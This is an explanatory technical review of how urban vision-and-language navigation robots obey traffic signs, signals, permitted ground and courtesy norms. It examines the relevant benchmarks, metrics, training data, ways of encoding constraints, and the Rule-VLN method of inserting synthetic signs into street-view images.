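# Rule Compliance in Urban Vision-and-Language Navigation Robots

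## Street robots, spoken directions and the rules that apply to them

Vision-and-language navigation (VLN) is the task of following natural-language directions through a place that a machine perceives only through its cameras. The directions can be spoken or typed, and they can describe every turn or just name a destination. Researchers first studied the task indoors and later extended it to streets, where a robot shares space with cars and pedestrians, and signs, traffic lights, markings and ordinary manners limit what it may do. Rule compliance means staying within those limits on the way to the destination, so a robot can reach its destination and still fail to comply.

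*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) dates vision-and-language navigation to 2018 and to Room-to-Room, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a common score) in which a program, called an agent, follows directions through scanned buildings. The first agent reached its goal in about 20% of trials in buildings that were new to it; the best methods now exceed 85% in idealised simulations. Street versions followed soon after Room-to-Room, according to another survey, *From Instruction Following to Cognitive Navigation* (2026).

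### The machines

*SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper from UCLA and the delivery company Coco Robotics, lists delivery robots, electric wheelchairs and e-scooters as machines that are becoming more common on sidewalks. Delivery robots already operate in several American cities, and new ones keep arriving. Egitto (2026), in *Self-driving delivery robots begin exploring the sidewalks of Arlington*, reported that the company Avride had put at least one on the streets of Arlington, Virginia, to map a two-mile radius. Commercial delivery robots need not take directions in words, but they are relevant here because they meet the same kerbs, signs and people as robots that do.

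*GuideNav* (2025) describes a robot guide dog for blind people, built from a commercial four-legged robot, a rigid harness handle and a single camera. In one trial, a handler and the robot covered 1,010 metres from a home to a church in about 21 minutes. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (Golemo and Moniz, 2026) presents an open-source design that costs about $2,000 and responds to the handler's turn commands. If a robot guide dog breaks a posted rule, it takes its handler along, and the handler may be unable to see the sign.

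Four-legged robots also walk on their own. One using the system in *From Routes to Steps* (2026) received directions of 14 to 120 words but no map. It completed 14 of 23 outdoor trials in places such as parks, residential areas and a parking area.

### One trip through Zurich

Patel, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *WayTrace*, asked a robot with wheels on the ends of its legs to "Go to the nearest Starbucks", which was 426 metres away through the centre of Zurich. A web map supplied walking directions once, at the start. Every two seconds, a model on a remote server used those directions, a satellite image of the surroundings and the camera images from the last 15 metres to decide whether to issue a new short command, such as "cross the road to the left". A second model, on the robot, turned the command into a path of ten points on the current camera image, and a motion controller steered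 the robot along it. Over 26 commands, the robot crossed two streets with tram tracks, passed roadworks, went down two sets of stairs and stopped beside the Starbucks signboard.

Patel and colleagues record no interventions on this trip. The operator paused the robot once to check for a tram, because the system cannot yet react to trams, but did not change its commands or path. There was also a fault at one crossing that someone checking only the destination would have missed. The command to cross came several metres early, so the robot entered the road to one side of the zebra stripes and reached them only partway across.

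Both models in that system are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. A VLM is trained on internet-scale images and text, so it has some knowledge of what a crosswalk, a puddle or a construction fence is. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers can place a VLM nearer to the motors or further away. It can output joint movements directly, set waypoints, or pick from a list of candidate moves. In the paper's hiking robot, ROAM, the VLM labels what is in view and gives each label a risk value (low for a gravel path, moderate for grass, high for water), and other software controls the walking. VLMs are slow. In the Zurich system, the remote model took about 1.3 seconds per decision, during which a robot moving at 1.1 metres a second travels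 about 1.4 metres. A fast controller therefore has to handle whatever appears in front of the robot, while most of the knowledge about crossings is in the slow models.

### Hopping between photographs, or moving through space

VLN takes two forms. In the graph form, the world is a set of photographs with links between them. *Touchdown* (Chen, Suhr and colleagues, 2018) built a street version from Google Street View, with 29,641 panoramas of New York City joined by 61,319 links. The agent has four actions. *Forward* moves it along the link it faces to the next panorama, *left* and *right* turn it to the nearest link on that side, and *stop* ends the trial. Because the agent jumps directly from one panorama to the next, it cannot hit a lamp post, drift off the sidewalk or arrive at a crossing too late for the green light.

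Crowd workers wrote the directions while following a set route, and other workers checked them by trying to find a toy bear at the end. This produced 9,326 examples. One begins "Turn and go with the flow of traffic", then sends the reader left at the first traffic light and past two more to a white building with American flags. Here the flow of traffic serves as a landmark that shows which way to face, not as a rule. The links have no direction, so an agent can move against the traffic as easily as with it. None of the three scores depends on which way the traffic runs, though one marks down a successful trip if it strays from the reference route. Chen and colleagues also told the writers not to refer to any text in the images, including street names, so training on these directions does little to teach a model to read signs.

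In the continuous form, the robot has exact coordinates and a heading, and it can stand anywhere the ground allows. It either moves by small steps and turns, or picks a more distant point and a local controller takes it there. It can collide with things, and its movements are slightly inaccurate. *SimWorld-Robotics* (Zhuang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) sets the task in simulated cities. The robot receives one instruction at a time, with a picture of what it should see after following it. There are four types of instruction: face a certain way, move along the road, turn at an intersection, and reach the destination. Harder tasks add obstacles, pedestrians and vehicles.

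A good score in simulation is weak evidence of how a robot will perform on a real street. Wang and colleagues tested several systems on a physical robot in ten real scenes. A camera-only model that succeeded in 61% of simulated trials succeeded in 22% of the real ones. A system with separate planning and control succeeded in 51% of the real trials.

### What counts as arriving

Most VLN scores depend on where the agent stops. The success rate is the share of trials in which it stops close enough to the goal, typically within 3 metres. Task completion (TC), which Chen and colleagues defined for street panoramas, requires the agent to stop at the goal panorama or at one directly linked to it. Shortest-path distance (SPD) is the distance through the graph from the agent's last panorama to the goal, averaged over trials, so lower is better. SPD distinguishes an agent that stops a block short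 from one that stops across town, while TC gives both zero. Success weighted by path length (SPL) gives less credit for a success if the route was roundabout. None of these metrics penalizes breaking a rule on the way.

A test can make following a rule part of its definition of success. Patel and colleagues count a simulated mission as successful only if the robot stops within 5 metres of the destination and keeps at least half of its path across each road on the zebra crossing. This is stricter than most tests, but a robot that joins the zebra crossing partway across the road, like the one in Zurich, could still pass.

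### Four kinds of rule

The rules that a street robot meets fall into signs, signals, permitted ground and courtesy norms.

A sign is fixed in place and rules out certain moves. *Rule-VLN* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which studies sign-reading on the *Touchdown* streets, translates each sign into the moves that remain. At a no-right-turn sign, for example, an agent may go straight, turn left or turn back. The visual differences between signs can be slight. A red circle means a prohibition and a blue one means an obligation, and either takes up very little of a street image.

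A robot that obeys traffic signals must be able to wait, because the same crosswalk is open on green and closed on red. In *Walk With Me*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a wheeled robot for delivery and for guiding blind people. At each step, a VLM decides whether the robot should proceed or wait, using cues such as the traffic light, vehicle movement and crowd density. Waiting has no effect in a graph of still photographs, where a red light stays red.

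Permitted ground means the surfaces a robot may use. For most of the robots above, that is the sidewalk, plus the crosswalk when they cross, but not lawns or the roadway. In Liu and colleagues' short simulated tests, a robot fails as soon as it leaves the sidewalk region. Often nothing on site marks the boundary. On a hike around the Seealpsee, a Swiss lake, Miki and colleagues' robot passed pastures that it could have crossed safely but had to avoid because they were farmers' private property. The boundary can also change at short notice, in ways a sidewalk map would not show. A DoorDash robot making a food delivery entered the scene of a police operation in June 2026, according to KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026).

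Courtesy norms are unwritten expectations about behaviour near people. Zhang and colleagues mention personal space, passing conventions, movements that others can interpret, and leaving people's activities undisturbed. Liu and colleagues simulate pedestrians who queue and others who gesture for the robot to stop. A real lapse occurred in Chicago, where a runner filmed a cluster of Coco delivery robots in her way on a sidewalk. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), the company explained that an error had made several robots leaving their station reroute at the same time. Each robot would presumably have been unremarkable alone, so this kind of failure is hard to find by testing one robot at a time.

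Traffic rules are legal requirements set by statute or shown by a sign, signal or marking. They cover signs, signals and much of permitted ground. Social rules consist of traffic rules and courtesy norms.

### Rule-keeping and collision avoidance

Suppose a delivery robot ignores a No Entry sign that applies to it and drives down a smooth, empty street. It hits nothing and arrives early, so the trip counts as perfect if only collisions are measured. Wen and colleagues separate two questions, "can I go?" and "may I go?". A depth camera helps answer only the first, because it measures distance and can detect the signpost but not the prohibition.

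A robot can obey every traffic rule, keeping to the sidewalk, waiting for green and crossing on the stripes, and still run into a pole. Patel and colleagues note that the paths their model draws can pass close to a pole or straight through a parked bicycle, because the model works out the route but takes little account of the robot's clearance. Their motion controller has to correct for that.

In a real-world test on a campus in Zurich, Miki and colleagues deliberately shifted the planned path onto grass with no obstacles. A planner that used only geometry followed the shifted path across the grass. ROAM, whose VLM had marked the gravel path as the preferred area, stayed on the gravel. Better obstacle detection would not have helped the geometric planner, because there was nothing to collide with in either case.

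In the short tests of Liu and colleagues, hitting an obstacle and leaving the sidewalk both end the trial, so the completion rate alone does not show which occurred. On their long routes, they count collisions and departures from the permitted lane separately. With guide robots, a gap that is wide or high enough for the robot may still be too small for the person holding the handle. *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human* (2026) therefore adds a smartphone's view to the robot's own depth sensing.

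### Which rules bind a robot

A No Entry sign at the end of a one-way street is meant for drivers, so a pedestrian on the sidewalk can legally walk past it. Whether the sign applies to a robot on the same sidewalk depends on the robot's legal classification, which may differ between machines. An electric wheelchair carries a person and a robot guide dog walks beside one, so it would be strange to hold either to a sign for cars. A delivery robot is harder to classify. Egitto's report calls Avride's machine a "personal delivery device", which is neither a car nor a pedestrian, and the duties of such a device depend on local statute.

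Test designers have to decide whether a robot counts as a pedestrian or a vehicle, and their choice affects what a violation means. Patel and colleagues treat their robot as a pedestrian that travels on sidewalks, crosses at crosswalks and takes its route from a map of footpaths. Street View panoramas are mostly taken from a car on the roadway, where an agent that moves past a No Entry sign is doing what a driver must not do. A robot on the adjacent sidewalk might be allowed to pass the same sign. A violation rate based on drivers' signs could therefore overstate how often a sidewalk robot would break the law. It could also understate it, because an agent that moves from one panorama to the next never has to stay on the sidewalk or find the crosswalk.

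## Why agents built to reach a goal break rules

### Two graphs of the same streets

Geometric connectivity describes which places a robot can physically move between, and semantic connectivity describes which of those moves the rules in force also permit. Wen and colleagues formalise the difference with a graph G = (V, E_geo), where V is the set of places and E_geo is the set of links between neighbouring places. A mask assigns each link 1 if the rules allow the move and 0 if they prohibit it. The links marked 1 form the subset E_sem, and the agent has to reach its destination using only those links.

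Suppose two street corners are connected by a 400-metre street with a No Entry sign and by a legal 600-metre route around the block. Both routes are in E_geo, but only the longer one is in E_sem.

The mask can forbid travel in one direction along a street and allow it in the other, which the undirected links in *Touchdown* cannot represent. The mask's value for a move depends on the part of the image in the direction of that move, so the definition covers rules shown by a visible sign but not rules without one, such as a law against crossing mid-block.

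Standard VLN has no mask, so in effect it treats E_sem and E_geo as the same set and every existing link as a legitimate move. Wang and colleagues express the general aim of VLN training as maximising the chance that the agent ends within a set distance of the target. This objective does not depend on the route, so an agent that takes the forbidden street does as well as one that goes round the block. If longer routes also give more chances to get lost, taking the forbidden street is the better choice under this objective. Wen and colleagues call this the "goal-driven trap".

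This explains why an agent has no incentive to comply, but not what causes it to break a particular rule. Many agents learn by copying example routes rather than by optimising that expression directly. The violations could come from those routes, from the scores researchers use to choose between models, or from a failure to see the signs, and each cause would need a different fix.

### Routes from planners

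Imitation learning trains an agent to pick the same moves as an example route when shown the images along it. If a shortest-path planner working on E_geo produced the routes, some will run down forbidden streets, and the agent will learn those moves as correct. Wang and colleagues list a "shortest path bias" among the characteristics of Room-to-Room, the original indoor benchmark. In *SocialNav*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that most navigation methods concentrate on short paths and collision avoidance, which can lead to jaywalking and cutting across landscaped lawns.

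Nearly all the example routes in *Touchdown* were legal for a car, at least in their direction of travel. Chen and colleagues picked pairs of panoramas at random and used Google's directions service, which follows the permitted direction of traffic, to find a route between them. They then cut the routes into shorter pieces and filled small gaps automatically. If an agent trained on these routes drives past a No Entry sign, it is unlikely to have learned that from illegal examples.

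Legal examples left a different gap in the agent's training. The directions never led down a street that a sign had closed, so the agent could copy every route correctly without looking at the signs.

There is weak evidence that training on a planner's routes can make a robot leave the sidewalk more often. In *From Imitation to Alignment*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) built FlowPilot, a sidewalk navigation model that steers towards a GPS position using one camera. In simulation, they fine-tuned it on corrections from A*, a standard shortest-path planner. Its success rate rose from 42% to 55%, but the share of trials in which it left the sidewalk rose from 1% to 14%. When they trained it only to copy the corrections, that share reached 46%. The planner may have treated the ground beyond the sidewalk as free to cross, or the model may have overfitted to a small set of corrections. On a second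 simulated robot, copying the corrections lowered the share from 7% to 2%, so the pattern is not consistent.

A cleaner test would be to train the same model twice, once on shortest routes through E_geo and once on shortest routes through E_sem. If planner routes cause the rule-breaking, the model trained on E_sem routes should break fewer rules, even though its routes also came from a shortest-path planner.

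### Routes from people walking

Web videos of people walking through cities are plentiful and show real streets. In *CityWalker*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model on more than 2,000 hours of walking and driving videos. Software estimated the camera's movement from frame to frame, and the model learned to predict the next five movements. The paper lists adherence to traffic signals among the things such videos naturally capture, which assumes that the walkers obey the signals. The training loss measures how well the model matches their movements, recognises arrival and predicts what the next frames will look like. It has no term for rules, so if a walker crosses on red, the model learns to cross on red.

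*UrbanNav* (Mei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) filtered its videos more strictly. It removed clips in which the camera tilted too much or pointed away from the direction of travel, and clips that showed more than five people in more than three frames. This cut the number of routes from 106,603 to 47,008. The paper describes no filter for jaywalking. The crowd filter might even remove good examples, such as clips of a group waiting at a busy crossing.

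Guo and colleagues' experiments help separate the effects of planner routes and walking videos. They trained successive versions of one model, adding one kind of data each time, and tested each version on 180 simulated trips, 20 in each of nine scenes. Each trip was 20 or 100 metres long. A* generated the planner routes, but only on a network of sidewalks, crosswalks and other permitted paths. The rule annotations included 1.2 million images on which people had outlined the areas where pedestrians may walk, by law and by custom.

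The main measure of rule-keeping, the distance compliance rate, is the share of a trip's distance on permitted ground, averaged over all trips. Failed trips count as zero, so the rate rises when the model succeeds more often, even if its successful trips are no more compliant. Dividing the rate by the success rate gives the average compliance of successful trips, shown in the last column below.

| Training data | Success rate | Distance compliance rate | Compliance within successes |
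|---|---|---|---|
| Robot routes only | 65.0% | 58.0% | 89% |
| Walking videos added | 76.7% | 62.9% | 82% |
| Planner routes on permitted paths added | 82.2% | 69.8% | 85% |
| Rule annotations and other reasoning data added | 84.4% | 78.2% | 93% |

Guo and colleagues report that the walking videos improved compliance from 58.0% to 62.9%. Within successful trips, however, compliance fell from 89% to 82%. The 21 additional successes may have been harder trips. If the original 117 had stayed as compliant as before, the additional ones would have spent only about 42% of their distance on permitted ground. Either way, the videos did more to teach the model to reach its destination than to stay on permitted ground.

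Jaywalking in the videos is unlikely to be the main explanation, because three older models that had learned only from robot routes did worse in the same test. Their compliance within successful runs was 61% to 72%, compared with 76% for CityWalker. A model that copies pedestrians would also be expected to cross on red or in the middle of a block, but the baseline routes that Guo and colleagues illustrate include lawns, green belts and a dry streambed, where people filming a city walk presumably seldom go. The planner routes were associated with slightly better compliance, which suggests that a shortest-path planner does little harm if it runs on the right graph.

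To test directly whether models learn to jaywalk by imitation, researchers could label the jaywalking in a set of videos, then train one model with those clips and another without them. If the first model crossed on red more often but both cut across lawns equally often, that would suggest imitation.

### Scores that depend on arrival and distance

A benchmark score affects an agent's behaviour when researchers train on it or use it to choose a model. Chen and colleagues, for example, decided when to stop training by checking shortest-path distance (SPD) on a separate set of routes. If two versions of an agent stop equally close to the goal, this check gives no reason to choose the one that kept the rules.

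Success weighted by path length (SPL) does take account of the route. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, reported the recommendations of a working group that wanted a single main score for navigation. They defined it as

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where N is the number of trips, Sᵢ is 1 if trip i succeeds and 0 if it fails, pᵢ is the length of the path that the agent took, and ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path. If an agent succeeds every time but always travels twice the shortest distance, its SPL is 0.5.

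The definition leaves open whether "shortest" means shortest possible or shortest permitted. In the example of the two corners, the choice gives these scores:

| Reference length | Agent that takes the forbidden street (400 m) | Agent that takes the legal route (600 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m, shortest possible | 400/400 = 1.0 | 400/600 = 0.67 |
| 600 m, shortest permitted | 600/600 = 1.0 | 600/600 = 1.0 |

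With the 400-metre reference, the agent that obeys the sign loses a third of its score. Correcting the reference to 600 metres removes that loss, but the agent that disobeys it still scores 1.0, because the formula divides by the longer of the reference path and the agent's own path. SPL therefore cannot penalise the violation under either reference.

How much obeying a rule lowers a robot's score also depends on trip length. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that a robot must follow a short path closely to get a high SPL, while long paths leave room for deviations. A 200-metre legal detour reduces the score to 0.67 on a 400-metre trip but only to 0.91 on a 2-kilometre one. But SPL does not penalise pauses, as *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes, so a robot loses nothing by waiting at a red light. A score based on time could penalise the wait, unless the reference time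 included it.

Guo and colleagues found a small trade-off of this kind. After a final stage of training that rewarded their model for staying clear of forbidden areas, its distance compliance rate rose from 78.2% to 82.5% and its success rate from 84.4% to 86.1%, but its SPL fell from 79.4% to 77.4%. They attribute the fall to the less direct routes that compliance requires. Anyone choosing between the two versions by SPL alone would pick the less compliant one.

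Anderson and colleagues suggested counting infractions, such as contact with obstacles, but only as one of several optional measures alongside success weighted by path length (SPL). Recent results still often focus on whether the robot reached its goal. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) reports that a policy trained on walking tours succeeded in 92.6% of test episodes, took paths within 8% of the straight-line length, and spent about a quarter of a second per episode inside anyone's personal space. The last figure covers a courtesy norm, but none of the three depends on whether the policy crossed at a crosswalk.

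A score that compares the agent's route with a legal reference route can penalise forbidden shortcuts, but it also penalises other legal routes. To find out how much scores contribute to violations, researchers could keep the training data fixed and select one saved version of a model by SPL and another by fewest violations. If the two versions hardly differ in violations, changing the score will not reduce violations unless the training changes too.

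### Successful trips with collisions

*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, October 2026) shows how much unsafe conduct a success rate can hide, although it covers collisions rather than rule-breaking. The benchmark tested six published agents, without retraining them, on 1,839 trips through simulated buildings that were new to them. A trip counted as a success if it ended within the usual 3 metres of the goal. The simulator recorded a contact whenever the edge of the navigable floor area cut short a forward step.

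Between 38.5% and 56.8% of each agent's successful trips included at least one contact. OmniNav had the highest success rate and also the highest share of successful trips with contact. The median first contact came 32% to 46% of the way through the trip, so these were not just bumps on the final approach.

Simulators usually let an agent slide along a wall after hitting it. Pham and colleagues repeated the trips with sliding turned off, so that a blocked agent stayed where it was. Success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, and OmniNav's fell the most, from 67.5% to 31.4%. Depending on the agent, 44% to 91% of the trips that had succeeded with contact now failed, compared with 11% to 42% of those that had succeeded without it. Published success rates therefore depend partly on a simulator setting that only three of the papers surveyed by Pham and colleagues state.

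Measured contact rates also depend on how contact is detected. Some researchers infer a collision when the agent fails to move. With sliding on, an agent that hits a wall keeps moving along it, so this method missed 77.7% to 87.6% of the trips that included a contact. For one agent, ETP-R1, it would have detected contact in 6.4% of successful trips instead of 41.7%.

The general lesson also applies to rules, because a score based on the final position does not reflect travel on a forbidden street any more than it reflects a scraped wall. The percentages can't be applied to rules, since they come from static interiors without traffic signs, and a recorded contact does not indicate force or damage. The closest equivalent for rules in the work above is CityWalker's 76% compliance, meaning that about a quarter of the distance in its successful trips was on forbidden ground.

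Rules are also harder to test in this way. Turning off sliding penalizes collisions, but no physics setting penalizes ignoring a sign, so test designers have to write each rule into the test. Collisions also tend to hold an agent back, whereas breaking a rule often shortens its route. Pham and colleagues added a guard that stopped risky forward steps and turned the agent away. With sliding off, it raised the success rates of five agents by 6.9 to 29.3 points. A guard against forbidden streets will often have to lengthen the trip, so there is less reason to expect it to raise success rates.

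### Small signs beside open roads

An agent may also break a rule because it never registers the sign. Wen and colleagues argue that current models rely too much on the obvious shape of the road and fail to connect small visual cues with what those cues permit. A sign can also be out of view. To make the signs visible to FLAME, one of their test agents, they widened its field of view from the usual 60 degrees to 120 and retrained it.

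Their experiments with inserted signs give an idea of how much sign size matters. They gave FLAME a rule checker that shows a VLM the street with the sign outlined, plus an enlarged crop of the sign. On the hardest version of the test, these aids lowered the constraint violation rate (violations per step with a sign nearby, averaged over trips) only slightly, from 26.9% to 23.7%.

Agents can overlook even large features, such as a lawn that fills half the image. The untrained VLM behind Guo and colleagues' model often marked grass and vehicle lanes as walkable. A model that recognises grass must also connect it with a restriction. The rule annotations in the earlier table teach that connection. When Guo and colleagues added them along with other reasoning data, compliance among successful runs rose from 85% to 93%.

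He et al. found a related problem in how their model used its goal. Without a special gate, much of the model's attention (the weight it gives to each input) went to the goal's position rather than the scene. The gate reduced that concentration. Over 300 trials on 20-metre stretches of simulated sidewalk, the model left the sidewalk in 9% of trials without the gate and 1% with it, while its success rate was 29% without the gate and 42% with it. A sidewalk edge takes up many pixels, so the size of the cue cannot explain the difference. However, the gate improved navigation in general, and the goal was a GPS position, so the result may not hold for an agent that follows spoken directions.

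An experimenter could enlarge a sign without changing anything else, and then state the same rule in words. If violations fall as the sign grows, the agent had trouble seeing it. If the agent still enters the forbidden street after being told the rule, either it gives the goal more weight than the rule or it cannot connect the words with the street.

### Penalties and prohibitions

A system's designer has to decide how a rule, once recognised, affects the choice of route. The rule can be a soft cost, which is a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh, or a hard constraint, which excludes any move that would break the rule.

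In the example of the two corners, suppose a planner adds a penalty of 100 metres to the forbidden street. That route now counts as 400 + 100 = 500 metres, which is still less than the legal 600, so the planner breaks the rule to save 200 metres. A penalty of 300 metres would make it comply here, but not where the legal route is 400 metres longer. With any finite penalty, the planner will break the rule if the legal detour is long enough. On a fixed map, a designer can set the penalty above the longest possible detour, and it then works like a prohibition until roadworks make some detour longer than the penalty.

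The final training stage in Guo and colleagues' work used a soft penalty for breaking rules. The reward combined a compliance term with terms for resembling an expert's route, moving smoothly and making progress. The compliance term depends on the path's average distance from forbidden ground and cannot exceed 2, so a path that stays well clear for most of its length can make up for a brief crossing. The training still raised compliance among successful runs from 93% to 96%.

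Wen and colleagues object to soft costs for this reason and treat signs as hard constraints. Once the forbidden street is removed from the graph, the planner takes the 600-metre route no matter how much time breaking the rule would save. But a hard constraint applies only to signs that the system detects and reads correctly, so their agent could still have a violation rate of 23.7%.

The main objection to hard constraints is that they can leave a robot stranded. In one version of Wen and colleagues' system, the checker could block forbidden moves but had no map for planning detours. This version had the lowest violation rate in the comparison, 21.3%, but completed only 6.5% of trips, compared with 9.0% for FLAME without a checker. Adding the detour map raised completion to 9.9% and the violation rate to 23.7%. Pham and colleagues faced the same problem with collisions. To avoid trapping the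 agent, their guard allows steps that its depth sensor has flagged after three vetoes in a row or twelve in one trip. A designer might accept an occasional brush with a wall to keep the robot from getting stuck, but the same allowance for traffic rules would amount to a programmed violation.

If the robot mistakes a parking sign on the legal 600-metre route round the block for a No Entry sign, a hard constraint rules out that route too, leaving the robot no way to reach the other corner. A soft penalty would keep it moving, but possibly on the forbidden street. With a penalty of 300 metres on each street, the legal route would count as 900 metres and the forbidden one as 700, so the robot would take the forbidden one.

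## How signs are inserted into street-view images to build a test

To test whether an agent obeys signs, researchers need trips on which a sign forbids a move the agent would otherwise make. *Touchdown* has hardly any, because its routes already follow the direction of traffic. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues released Rule-VLN, a benchmark that adds signs to the *Touchdown* photographs and changes which moves are legal, but keeps the same streets and written directions.

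Adding a sign requires the photographs themselves. Google's terms did not let Chen and colleagues distribute them, so the original release contained only numerical summaries of each image. Mehta, Artzi and colleagues (*Retouchdown*, 2020) later released all the panoramas, which show Manhattan, after blurring the faces and licence plates that reviewers had marked.

### A collection of signs and a table of moves

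Wen and colleagues assembled CityNav-Rules-73K, a collection of 73,937 samples of signs from different parts of the world, in 177 categories. It pairs descriptions of how signs look, such as "red circle", with commands, such as "no entry".

A program also needs the set of moves each sign permits, so GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, assigned each sign category a set chosen from straight, left, right and U-turn. For "no right turn", the set is straight, left and U-turn.

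Suppose an agent drives north into a crossroads and meets that sign. It can no longer turn east, but it can still go north, west or back south. If the road instead ends at a T-junction, "straight" is in the permitted set but there is no link in that direction, so the agent can only turn left or go back. Halfway along a block, where the only links lead forward and back, the sign doesn't change where the agent can go.

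The direction the sign faces also matters. An agent that enters the same crossroads heading east has the southern street on its right, so applying a "no right turn" sign meant for northbound traffic to this agent would close the wrong street. The benchmark's formal definition ties a prohibition to the view in the direction of the move, which suits a No Entry sign at the mouth of the closed street. A no-right-turn sign may stand straight ahead while the closed street is off to the side, so the definition works for such signs only together with the table of actions.

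The table has 177 × 4 = 708 entries, few enough for a person to check. A mistake in one row would recur everywhere that category appears, about 46 places on average, and the test could record violations for agents that read those signs correctly. Some entries have no single right answer. Whether a no-left-turn sign also bans a U-turn depends on local law, and a ban on lorries applies only to some vehicles.

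A table with one row per category also cannot represent a sign that applies to a single lane. *Driving by the Rules* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset that links the rules on traffic signs to particular lanes of a detailed road map.

Using signs from many countries makes it harder for an agent to do well by memorising one country's designs, which is useful if robots are to work in many places. But some of the signs may be unfamiliar to local drivers. A blue circle marks an obligation in Europe, but American road signs do not follow that convention, so a New York driver might not know what it means. Because the test mixes designs, its violation rate does not describe Manhattan or any other real city. Scoring the American designs separately would show how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar signs.

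### Where the signs go

A sign that forbids a turn is useless at a panorama with no turns. To find places where signs would make a difference, Wen and colleagues combined four measures into a criticality score:

- Degree centrality counts the links at a panorama, so it is high at junctions.
- Betweenness centrality reflects how many of the shortest paths across the network run through a panorama, so it is high at bottlenecks.
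- Path dependence reflects how much the network relies on a panorama, and so how hard it is to find a way round.
- Path frequency reflects how often trips pass through a panorama, and its purpose is to stop agents from relying on memorised shortcuts.

They selected 8,180 panoramas and divided them into four levels of difficulty.

| Level | Panoramas with signs | Share of instructions affected |
|---|---|---|
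| 1 | 1,941 | 31.44% |
| 2 | 2,029 | 54.79% |
| 3 | 2,163 | 74.52% |
| 4 | 2,047 | 91.13% |
| All four together | 8,180 | 99.93% |

The four sets add up to exactly 8,180, so each level has its own panoramas rather than building on the previous level's. Level 4 has about 5% more signs than level 1 but affects almost three times as many instructions. The test therefore gets harder mainly because the signs are in places that more trips pass through.

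Wen and colleagues report that the 8,180 panoramas make up 42.13% of all nodes, which implies a total of about 19,400. *Touchdown* has 29,641 panoramas, of which 8,180 would be 27.6%. The smaller total may include only the panoramas that trips pass through.

If an instruction counts as affected whenever its route passes an added sign, the agent may still be able to follow it exactly. For example, the route might go straight through a junction where the sign forbids a right turn. The 91.13% at level 4 would then be an upper limit on the share of trips that need a detour, and the true share could be much lower.

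The criticality score also puts signs where they interfere most with travel. Cities don't place signs this way, so how often an agent meets a sign in Rule-VLN is a poor guide to how often a robot would meet one on a real street. A rate per encounter depends less on sign placement, though it could still differ between busy and quiet junctions.

Manhattan's real signs remain in the photographs. Rule-VLN's rules seem to cover only the places where Wen and colleagues added a sign, so the test probably wouldn't count a violation if an agent drove the wrong way past a real one-way sign elsewhere. An added sign could also contradict a real one. If a real sign requires a right turn and the added sign forbids it, an agent that obeys the real sign breaks the rule that the test scores.

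### Painting a sign into a photograph

The editing software starts with the moves that should remain allowed at a panorama. It then retrieves a sign from the collection that matches those moves, keeping the sign's shape separate from the rule it displays.

Flattening a full circle of view into a rectangular panorama bends straight lines and stretches objects. A sign pasted in without correction would look wrong, so the software works on a crop and adjusts the sign's shape to fit the projection. A second model labels every pixel in the crop as road or not road. This road mask determines where the sign can stand, which keeps it out of the sky and off shopfronts.

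Two more masks mark the outline of the sign and the area on its face where the rule goes. A diffusion model then makes the image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At every step, the model receives both masks, the surrounding scene and a numerical summary of a reference picture of the sign. The masks are meant to keep the changes inside the outline. Wen and colleagues used a reference picture instead of a written description because image generators often garble text and attach colours or symbols to the wrong object.

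The last step is a filter for illegible signs. CLIP, a model that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers, scores how well each edited crop matches the name of its sign category:

s = cos(E_image(crop), E_text(category))

The filter then assumes that the scores come from two overlapping bell curves, one for poor edits and one for good ones:

p(s) = π₁ N(s; μ₁, σ₁²) + π₂ N(s; μ₂, σ₂²)

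Here μ and σ are the centre and width of each curve, and π is the share of edits that belongs to it. The software keeps the edits that belong to the higher-scoring curve and blends them back into their panoramas. This avoids choosing a fixed pass mark by hand, but it makes the standard relative, so the filter would still accept the better group even if most of the edits were hard to read.

### What the image scores measure

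Wen and colleagues report four standard measures of image quality. The last column of the table below gives the score that a photograph with no added sign would get, which follows from the measures' definitions.

| Measure | What it compares | Edited images | No sign added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR, in decibels | Error in each pixel | 32.41 | Infinite (perfect) |
| SSIM | Local brightness, contrast and structure | 0.928 | 1 (perfect) |
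| LPIPS | Features that a neural network extracts | 0.0503 | 0 (perfect) |
| FID | Overall statistics of two sets of images | 7.72 | 0 (perfect) |

These good scores support the claim that the editing leaves the rest of the scene largely intact. They do not show that a person could read the sign, since a photograph without any sign would score better on all four.

A rough calculation shows that PSNR depends little on whether the sign's face has a clear arrow or a smudge. A PSNR of 32.41 corresponds to a typical error of about 6 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A sign that covered 1% of the crop and differed from the background behind it by 60 would produce almost the same error, even if every other pixel were unchanged.

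The CLIP score comes closer to measuring legibility. The edited Rule-VLN images averaged 16.42, compared with 15.20 for images from FLUX.1-Fill, a general-purpose model for filling in parts of an image. The FLUX.1-Fill images also had a long tail of low scores that the Rule-VLN images lacked. Wen and colleagues take this as confirmation that the filter removes bad edits, but the filter discards images with low CLIP scores, so it would shorten the tail and raise the average even if CLIP were a poor measure of sign quality.

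CLIP could also miss the direction of the arrow, which is all that distinguishes a no-left-turn sign from a no-right-turn sign. Both signs might score well against the words "no right turn". If the diffusion model reversed the arrow and the filter accepted the image, an agent that obeyed the sign shown would break the rule in the table.

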